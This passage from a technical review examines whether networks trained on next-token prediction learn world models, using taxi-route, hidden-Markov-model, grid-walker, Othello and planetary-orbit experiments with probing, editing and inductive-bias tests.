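- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. It samples 30 continuations after the first history, and the model fails if any of them contains a token that it gives a probability of 1% or less after the second.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the model also treats as legal after only that one. Precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that are correct.

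### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on driving directions. They took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and then the turns, so the state was the current intersection and the destination. One dataset contained shortest paths, another shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and the third 91 million random walks. The researchers trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch to predict the next token.

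For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. The networks' most likely next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the last layer. The networks did much worse on the new tests than on these measures.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
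|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intersection read correctly by probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
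| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

For the last three rows, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones and let it continue. The two networks trained on shortest paths produced almost no valid routes when one turn in ten was replaced. The random-walk network performed well until replacements became very frequent. When the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, 51% of its routes were valid.

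A probe on the random-walk network found the current location 99% of the time, but for half the states the network treated two histories ending in the same place differently. It scored 100% on this compression test when the test looked only one token ahead.

Vafa and colleagues had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. An algorithm built a map from each network's routes, using real streets wherever possible and adding false ones only when a route required them. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross neighbouring streets. As a control, the researchers randomly relabelled turns in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map built from these altered routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors don't look like occasional mistakes in using a correct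 map.

The shortest-path networks' low recall is partly due to what they were trained to predict. A network that predicted its training data perfectly would give almost no probability to a legal turn that led away from the destination, so it could miss many legal continuations without making any mistake at its training task. The detours also put these networks on routes unlike any in their training data. These explanations are weaker for the random-walk network. The compression test can be passed, since a network trained on randomly generated Othello games scored 0.98 on it.

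Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in language models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, because it often judged the same further statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set.

### Updating a belief

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* tests behaviour without looking inside the network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a complementary approach, in which the experimenter chooses the process that generates the data, calculates what an ideal predictor should track, and looks for it in the activations. Such experiments often use a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each move. The tokens usually don't reveal the hidden state with certainty, so the best substitute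 is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

One such process has three hidden states. From state A it emits 0 and moves to B. From B it emits 1 and moves to C. From C it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A. It therefore outputs 0, then 1, then a new random bit, and repeats.

Suppose an observer doesn't know where in the cycle the process is, so each state has probability 1/3, and then sees a 1. The process was either in B, which always emits 1 and leads to C, or in C, which emits 1 half the time and leads to A. The current state therefore has a weight of 1/3 for C and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for A. Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 for C and 1/3 for A. If the next token is 0, the same calculation gives weights of 1/3 for B (from A) and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 for A (from C), so A and B are equally likely.

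In general, let η be the belief as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entries give the chance of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. The new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing x.

| Tokens seen | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
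| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The next token is 0 with probability 1/2 after both "1, 0" and "0, 1". If it is 0, the token after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only the next token's probabilities could not distinguish the two cases. These belief states serve the same purpose as the automaton's states did for street directions, because two histories with the same belief have the same distribution over all futures.

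### Belief geometry in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next token represent beliefs about the hidden state. They trained four-layer networks with 64 activations per position on ten-token sequences from hidden Markov models. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so a belief about them can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the last layer's activations to the beliefs reproduced this fractal closely, even when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input. In the unshuffled data, it emerged gradually during training.

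The fractal doesn't show that the network represents more than it needs to predict the next token. In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe that can recover one can also recover the other.

The researchers' second process can separate beliefs about the hidden state from next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and starts again. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its five hidden states, and many of them give the same odds for the next token. Shai and colleagues found that distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's linear representations of them (R² = 0.95), whereas distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that such distances are meaningful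 because histories with nearby beliefs must have similar futures.

This result is good evidence that the network kept distinctions that its current prediction didn't require. However, no single layer represented these beliefs well. A linear map recovered them only when it was fitted to the activations of all the layers together, and having more inputs makes a good fit easier. The last layer had lost some of the distinctions. This is consistent with the redundancy argument, because that layer's activations feed only the current prediction.

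Training produced a linear representation of the beliefs, but optimal prediction doesn't require one. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also didn't change the beliefs inside their trained networks to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs about the hidden state in six existing language models. They gave the language models prompts of 20,000 tokens from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the language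 models held some information beyond those probabilities.

When Balcells and colleagues replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those that the new beliefs implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But a belief contains the next-token probabilities as one component, and changing that component might explain the whole shift. When the researchers changed only the rest of the belief, the change was visible in later layers, but they don't know whether it affected predictions further ahead. The models' predictions were also far from perfect. In most cases, Qwen3.5-9B, the best-studied model, did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens.

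### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines where a network keeps information that isn't needed to predict the next token, using a process simple enough to solve exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. It must end at a given target, and all paths that do so are equally likely. The network receives only the moves, in sequences of eight.

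The walker's future depends only on its position relative to the target and the number of steps left. Suppose the target is the centre, (0, 0), and the walker is at (x, y) with τ steps left. In the diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, every move changes u and v by +1 or −1 each. The probability of a move that changes them by Δu and Δv is

¼ (1 − Δu·u/τ)(1 − Δv·v/τ)

At (2, 0) with 14 steps left, the walker moves left, towards the target, with probability ¼(8/7)² ≈ 33%. It moves right with probability 18%, and up or down with probability 24% each.

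Predicting one step takes less information than predicting the whole walk. At the centre, each of the four moves has a probability of 25%, however many steps remain. But if the walker then moves right, the chance that it immediately steps back is 28.0% with 17 steps left and 29.0% with 13. In another version, obstacles are at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0), so a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can move only up or down, with equal probability. The next step has the same probabilities from all three positions, but their futures differ because only one is the target.

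The experiment used 36 small transformers, trained on three versions of the process: one with the target at the centre, one with two possible targets and one with obstacles. All came within 0.015% of the lowest possible loss. Right after the first attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens, the activations depended almost entirely on three numbers: x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps taken. In the networks selected for this test, a linear function of these numbers explained 86 to 99% of the variation in the average activations for each position and time. The networks also represented the three positions between the obstacles distinctly.

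Attention computes these numbers by averaging. Each move contributes a direction, with left opposite right and up opposite down, and the average of these directions gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. Each move also contributes a signal for its position in the sequence, and the average of these signals depends only on t.

The resulting representation was nearly the same in networks trained on different versions, with a CKA of 0.95 to 0.97 between most of them. The next stage of the layer adapted it to each version. For example, the CKA between the network trained on the simplest version and a one-layer network trained with obstacles fell from 0.82 to 0.43. A high CKA can hide differences in small components, but the linear fit is independent evidence that the activations contain little besides position and time.

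The network discarded the order of the moves, which makes no difference to the future, and kept a shared set of coordinates. This is more informative than the fact that a probe can read the position. The position is just the sum of the moves, and Li and colleagues' definition of a learned world model would exclude such a simple function of the input.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single set of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Even the worst network came within 0.26% of the lowest possible loss. Probes could read the position and time from the networks' hidden states, but the same three numbers explained only 48 to 79% of the variation. The recurrent networks tracked the walker without keeping its coordinates in a separate stage.

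### What the architecture adds

Perfect prediction requires more of a recurrent network, which must give different hidden states to any two histories with different futures. Its hidden state is all it keeps of the past, so if it gave "1, 0" and "0, 1" the same hidden state in the three-state process, it would make the same prediction for both after a further 0, and at least one of those predictions would be wrong. It may mix other information into its hidden states, as the grid networks did.

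A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to store a summary of the past at every step. It must still tell the two histories apart by the time the difference affects a prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that even perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a transformer's final activations contain a belief state. On the grid, a single average summarises the past, and transformers may learn it because it is easy to compute. No equally simple formula works for Manhattan's irregular streets, which may be one reason the taxi networks did worse.

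Teoh and colleagues add a requirement that next-token prediction lacks. They train the transformer so that a second, small network can predict its final activations at the next step from its current ones and the next token. If both the next-token and next-activation predictions are perfect, the current activations must contain a belief state. This is because the current activations give the probabilities of the next token, and together with that token they give the next activations, so repeating these two steps gives the distribution of the entire future.

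They tested this on the random taxi routes, but trained for six passes through the data instead of one. Ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid with 75% detours, compared with 0.50 and 74% in the original study. Part of the earlier incoherence may therefore have come from stopping training too soon. The additional requirement raised the scores to 0.71 and 95%. Another method, which trains the network to predict several future tokens at once, also reached 95% on detours, but its compression score was only 0.64. A network can therefore become better at handling detours without treating equivalent histories more alike.

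## What was found inside a model trained on Othello moves

A network trained on random Othello games did far better than the taxi networks at treating equivalent histories alike. Since 2022, researchers have examined what Othello networks compute between reading the moves and predicting the next one.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn.

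Suppose letters name the rows and numbers the columns, with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5. Black plays C5, which flips D5 to black. White plays C6, which flips it back. A network given only the moves C5 and C6 gets no direct information about D5, although that square has changed colour twice and affects which moves are legal next. There are far too many possible games to memorise. A short program can compute the true board from any list of moves, so researchers can check a network's activations against it.

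### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per position to predict the next move. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the version trained on championship games and 0.01% for the one trained on random games. An untrained network's top move was illegal 93% of the time.

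One test for memorisation removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the random training set. The network's error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

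| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on trained networks than on an untrained one. The nonlinear probes did much better on the trained networks, so their success can't come only from what the probes themselves can compute.

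Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and repeated this in each later layer. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 edits to boards that can occur in play, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. Over another 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

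The second result is hard to explain if the network only associates familiar boards with their legal moves. Its later layers must combine information about separate squares in a way that still works when the combination is unfamiliar. However, each edited board differed from the original by only one square, so the test doesn't cover arbitrary boards.

The same method also shows which squares matter to a prediction. In the network trained on random games, changing a square usually affected the prediction only if that square helped make the predicted move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as would be expected if it had learned something about which legal moves strong players choose.

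### Mine, yours and empty

The poor linear results depended on how the researchers had labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). On the network trained on random games, a linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained to predict black, white and empty.

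To see why the labels matter, let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let b be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc's colour is then the product mb, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. If the activations contain m and b separately, a linear probe can recover m, but only a nonlinear probe can recover the colour, as in the earlier example of a product of two bits. Predicting legal moves requires m but not the colour, because the rules of Othello treat black and white alike.

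The linear directions also make editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations in each layer, and this left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. They also found some of the steps by which the network arrives at the board:

- A square is empty if nobody has played there. The first attention step gathers the moves played so far, and after it a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.
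- Some attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier positions, look only at the current player's moves. Others look only at the opponent's.
- A linear probe can read which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc shifts the predictions towards those for a board where that disc didn't flip, with 0.49 errors on average instead of 1.69.

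In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the board filled up. This suggests that the network does not always work out the board before the moves. When few squares are empty, it may be able to find legal moves from simpler cues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the opponent's discs. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked at this stage, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network may therefore have several ways to find legal moves, or it may make a quick guess and refine it using the board.

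### A board computed by local rules

A transformer can't update the board after each move over a whole game, as a human player would, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier moves. If the network finishes computing the board after move 20 in its fifth layer, the first five layers at move 21 can't use the result. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers to run in sequence.

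In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons proposed that the network instead adds up the effects of many local rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends this work and describes a neuron that follows one such rule. If the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This rule can be wrong because it checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not whose discs are on them. Later layers then have to correct the result.

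The 2024 work found similar specialisation in how the network uses the board. A move is legal if it completes one of a limited number of line patterns, such as an opponent's disc followed by one of the player's own. Each playable square has between 15 and 18 of these patterns. Neurons in three of the later layers matched about three quarters of all the patterns almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses local rules, but they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. They also suggested that the network may be too large for its task, and that a smaller one, with less room to memorise rules, might have to learn something more like an algorithm.

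Other researchers replied that the network might have few alternatives to using many separate rules. A transformer has to examine all the squares at once, so even an ideal solution would contain separate checks for separate places. A program that loops over the board would also look like a mass of unrelated checks if they all ran in parallel. On this view, the network could be running a compact algorithm if the rules for different squares are shifted copies of one another, because a short description could then generate them all. "Patchwork" would be a better description if each set of rules has its own exceptions.

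Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (the sixth of eight, counting from zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced well-explained neurons with the trees' outputs, but was much less accurate when they removed those neurons.

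They also tested whether a neuron supports the particular pattern its tree describes. For each square, they chose two patterns that make the same move legal, then switched off the neurons for one of them. For squares outside the middle 4 × 4, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where only the pattern with its neurons off made the move legal, compared with 8% of those where only the other pattern did. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns, but the move usually kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network support it as well.

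These trees take the true board as an input, so they mainly describe how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, and less how it works out the board from the moves played. Singh and colleagues found fewer rule-like neurons in the earlier layers, which seem to build the board in a more distributed way. Their method also misses rules with many conditions, and circuits found by other researchers that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next.

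### Why the patchwork can give a correct board

The activations at each position are the sum of what earlier parts of the network have added. A linear probe's score for "D5 is yours" is therefore also a sum, with one term for each part. Suppose three local rules contribute +3, +2 and −1, the last by mistake. The total is +4, so the probe correctly reads "yours". Another network might contribute the +4 in a single step, using one general procedure for flips. The probe gives the same reading for both networks, and editing the total has the same effect on both, because the later layers also receive only the total.

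The definition of a world model discussed earlier has the same limitation, because it sets no condition on how the network computes its activations. A network can meet the definition with separate rules that repeat the same flipping logic for each part of the board, which Kumar and colleagues would call fractured.

A sum of rules should make mistakes that a correct general procedure for handling flips would not, because an unusual position can trigger too many wrong rules. A probe accuracy of 99.6% per square is consistent with such failures. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the probe would get every square right on only about 77% of boards. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in difficult positions.

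### How much of the board needs no flips

A probe can also score well on squares whose state is easy to guess from the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. He calls this level the floor. The ceiling is what the full input allows, which for Othello is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

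U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

Garg built a baseline for predicting the state of each square, adding information in stages. The move number and the square's location alone give 62% accuracy. Adding whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and its distance from the last move, raises this to 66%. Adding who placed each disc, and how long ago, raises it to about 80%. This last version describes the board as if discs never flipped. Much of its accuracy comes from empty squares, and it is right on only about 65% of occupied squares.

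| Labels and probe | Probe accuracy | Floor without flips | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty; linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty; nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty; linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for absolute colour is 74% accurate, which is worse than a method that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. Adding the network's activations to the record of who placed each disc didn't improve a linear probe's accuracy for absolute colour, but it added 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours", the labels Nanda and colleagues used. This strengthens the evidence from their labels, since disc placement alone can't account for it.

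The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg trained his probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. The best nonlinear probe in Li and colleagues' study was 98.3% accurate, which would be about 91% of the way from the same baseline to perfect accuracy, although the two studies used different test games.

Garg's floor excludes flips entirely, so a score of 0.92 shows that the network accounts for most flips. He notes that a floor that guessed flips by rules of thumb would be higher. The score therefore doesn't show whether the network uses a general procedure or, as the local-rules reading suggests, a large collection of good guesses.

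### When the network breaks the rules

The rules of Othello govern how one board can follow another, so a static board is only part of the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the network trained on random games generate 1,000 complete games by sampling from its own predictions. Of these games, 11.5% contained an illegal move, which works out at about 0.2% per move. This is much higher than the 0.01% error rate for the network's top-ranked moves, because sampling sometimes selects a move with low predicted probability.

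The training data matter here too. As Cao and colleagues point out, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games mostly failed to complete valid games when they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Like the taxi networks trained on shortest paths, it had learned from a narrow selection of possible sequences.

Cao and colleagues sorted illegal moves into three kinds: those to an occupied square, those to an empty square that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

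These networks never see illegal moves in training, so they aren't rewarded for labelling them. The information may be a by-product of tracking the board, or it could come from simpler cues. For example, a move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier move, because the four central squares aren't in the network's vocabulary. A program could detect the repetition without tracking any flips, yet the probes identified this kind of violation least well. A baseline like Garg's would help to separate the two explanations.

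A detector that doesn't need examples of illegal moves was weaker. It uses how far the activations shift from one move to the next. The shift tended to be smaller than usual around an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, and about 75% when Cao and colleagues first converted the activations into a larger set of sparse features. They didn't edit the activations to test whether these signals affect the network's predictions. They measured how reliably the network follows the rules over a whole game, but their study doesn't show how the network represents those rules.

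### What the case licenses about understanding

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello experiments as evidence that language models build world models and, with qualifications, understand the world. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that the editing experiments show more than that the board can be decoded from the network, because the board has a role in the network's predictions. In Wu's view, the experiments support the claim that the network applies a representation it has acquired. They don't establish that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, choose informative moves to learn from, or remember a new game later.

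Wu compares two systems with the same accurate map and the same method for finding routes. When they receive reports about a new area, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. Both answer every possible question about the original area correctly, so no further test on that area could tell them apart. Similarly, more tests of legal moves in Othello can't show whether the network can learn something else. Training did produce a representation of the board from examples, but that is evidence about the network together with its training procedure, which the finished network no longer has.

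Evidence about a mechanism can justify claims about cases nobody has tested. If a route-finding system uses an accurate map and a standard search algorithm, for example, one can prove that it will always give the shortest route. Wu allows a weaker, fallible version of this inference for neural networks, limited to a stated range of inputs. Nobody has such a proof for the Othello network, and its partly understood rules, late-game shortcuts and occasional illegal moves are reasons to keep the range narrow. The evidence supports the claim that the network tracks and uses the board in games of random legal play, with some errors, and that it can also use at least some boards one disc away from those it has computed. Researchers test separately whether the board also guides what the network learns next, by fine-tuning the network on new functions of the board.

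## Whether the knowledge carries over to new tasks

If a network has learned the rules behind its data, it should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on the same rules. A network that represents the Othello board, for instance, should quickly learn to predict which player has more discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. The test retrains the network on small new tasks and measures how it extrapolates to unseen inputs, whereas the probes discussed so far read the activations of a frozen network.

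The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner beats another on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible labellings, so a learner can do well only by favouring some labellings over others. A network that has learned the state of a game should favour labellings that depend only on that state.

### The inductive bias probe

In a world with a finite number of states, the test has four steps:

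1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all inputs leading to the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 different datasets, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

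R-IB = Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is how often it gives different answers to two inputs in different states.

A network needs to do well on both R-IB and D-IB. One that always answers 1 has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, and one that guesses separately for each input gets 0.5 on both. An ideal learner has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two states with random labels differ only half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. They don't count correct answers, because 100 examples don't determine the labels of many states.

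When states are continuous, as in planetary motion, the network is compared with an "oracle" that learns the same small tasks directly from the true states. If the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs, the network should too.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions.

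The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get when planets move little between observations, but the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting no movement.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of this state. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

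They also tested the network on gravitational force, which has the strength

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five random samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When a simple learner received the true states instead, the same search found the correct law all five times.

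Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all these predictions. If the predictions don't follow any short formula, the search could return a different formula for each sample even though the network applies the same complicated function throughout. The five formulas are good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it has several different laws.

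The test of force strength also depends on the planet's mass, m₁, which a network can hardly infer from a list of positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's own path. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion should reveal more about both masses. That network did no better, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

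Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did poorly on a similar test. Each received a planet's trajectory of 450 positions, with the force strength given at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. The test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces.

### Othello networks on new tasks

Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to Othello. They took all the inputs from openings that reach one particular board by playing the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network could not score well just by noticing that two games contained the same moves.

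They trained networks to predict Othello moves, then compared them on the small tasks with networks that started from random weights. Besides a transformer, they tested two recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM) and two versions of Mamba, a state-space network that, like the recurrent ones, carries a running summary of the past. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on a separate task, identifying whether black or white has more discs.

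| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | More discs, untrained | More discs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 76% | 79% |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 79% | 90% |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 75% | 96% |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 82% | 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 82% | 97% |

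Training the transformer to predict moves didn't make it treat identical boards more alike. Its score for this (R-IB) was 0.703 after training and 0.708 without it. Training also made it worse at telling different boards apart. The other four networks did treat identical boards more alike after training, but they too became worse at telling different boards apart.

The transformer's result is surprising because linear probes can recover almost the whole board from networks of this kind. But the order of the moves might mostly determine what the network learns next, as colour did in the earlier example where it was ten times larger than shape.

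The last two columns show that the networks carried some knowledge over. Training on moves improved every network's accuracy, and the transformer gained the most. This training also helped every network with two similar tasks, which asked whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board and whether it had more along the edges. Answering these questions requires adding up discs, so a network with a usable record of many squares can do it well. Random labels for each board don't follow such a pattern, so features like move order may matter more.

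The scores also depend on how much data the small tasks contain, so a single pair of scores doesn't describe a fixed property of the trained network. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 on R-IB and 0.853 on D-IB.

### States that allow the same next moves

If a network doesn't extrapolate according to the full state, it may use a coarser one. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it groups together states that allow the same legal next moves, a grouping they call the next-token partition.

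The simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions, who can step left, step right or stay put. The walker can't step left from position 1 or right from position 5, but can make all three moves from positions 2, 3 and 4. Legal moves are equally likely in the training data, so each move has a probability of 1/3 at these three inner positions. A network that treats them alike can still predict the probabilities of the next move perfectly.

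This is the redundancy argument applied to a single step. The inner positions allow different sequences of moves (two left steps in a row are legal from position 3 but not from position 2), but the network's last layer only has to represent the set of legal next moves, which is the same for all of them. The inner positions may therefore be partly merged in the representation that a new task reads from this layer.

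To test this, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.626 on same-move pairs and 0.710 on different-move pairs on the line, and 0.458 and 0.625 in Othello. The gap was statistically significant for every kind of network. A network that merged all states with the same legal moves would score 0 on same-move pairs, so the networks only partly group states by their legal moves.

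Othello networks showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on their predicted boards frequently matched those on the true boards.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how its data was encoded and how much of the past it could use. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each token started with a random vector, so the network had to learn from the orbits that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were next to each other.

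A linear readout from the trained network's token vectors recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate a force without accurate distances. This is a plausible cause of the failure, but the network needed some precise information about position to predict orbits so well, so it might also store positions in a nonlinear form or work them out in later layers.

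In experiments on simple waves, finer bins made a good map harder to learn. The unexplained share of variation in the coordinates was roughly proportional to

V^1.33 / D^1.15

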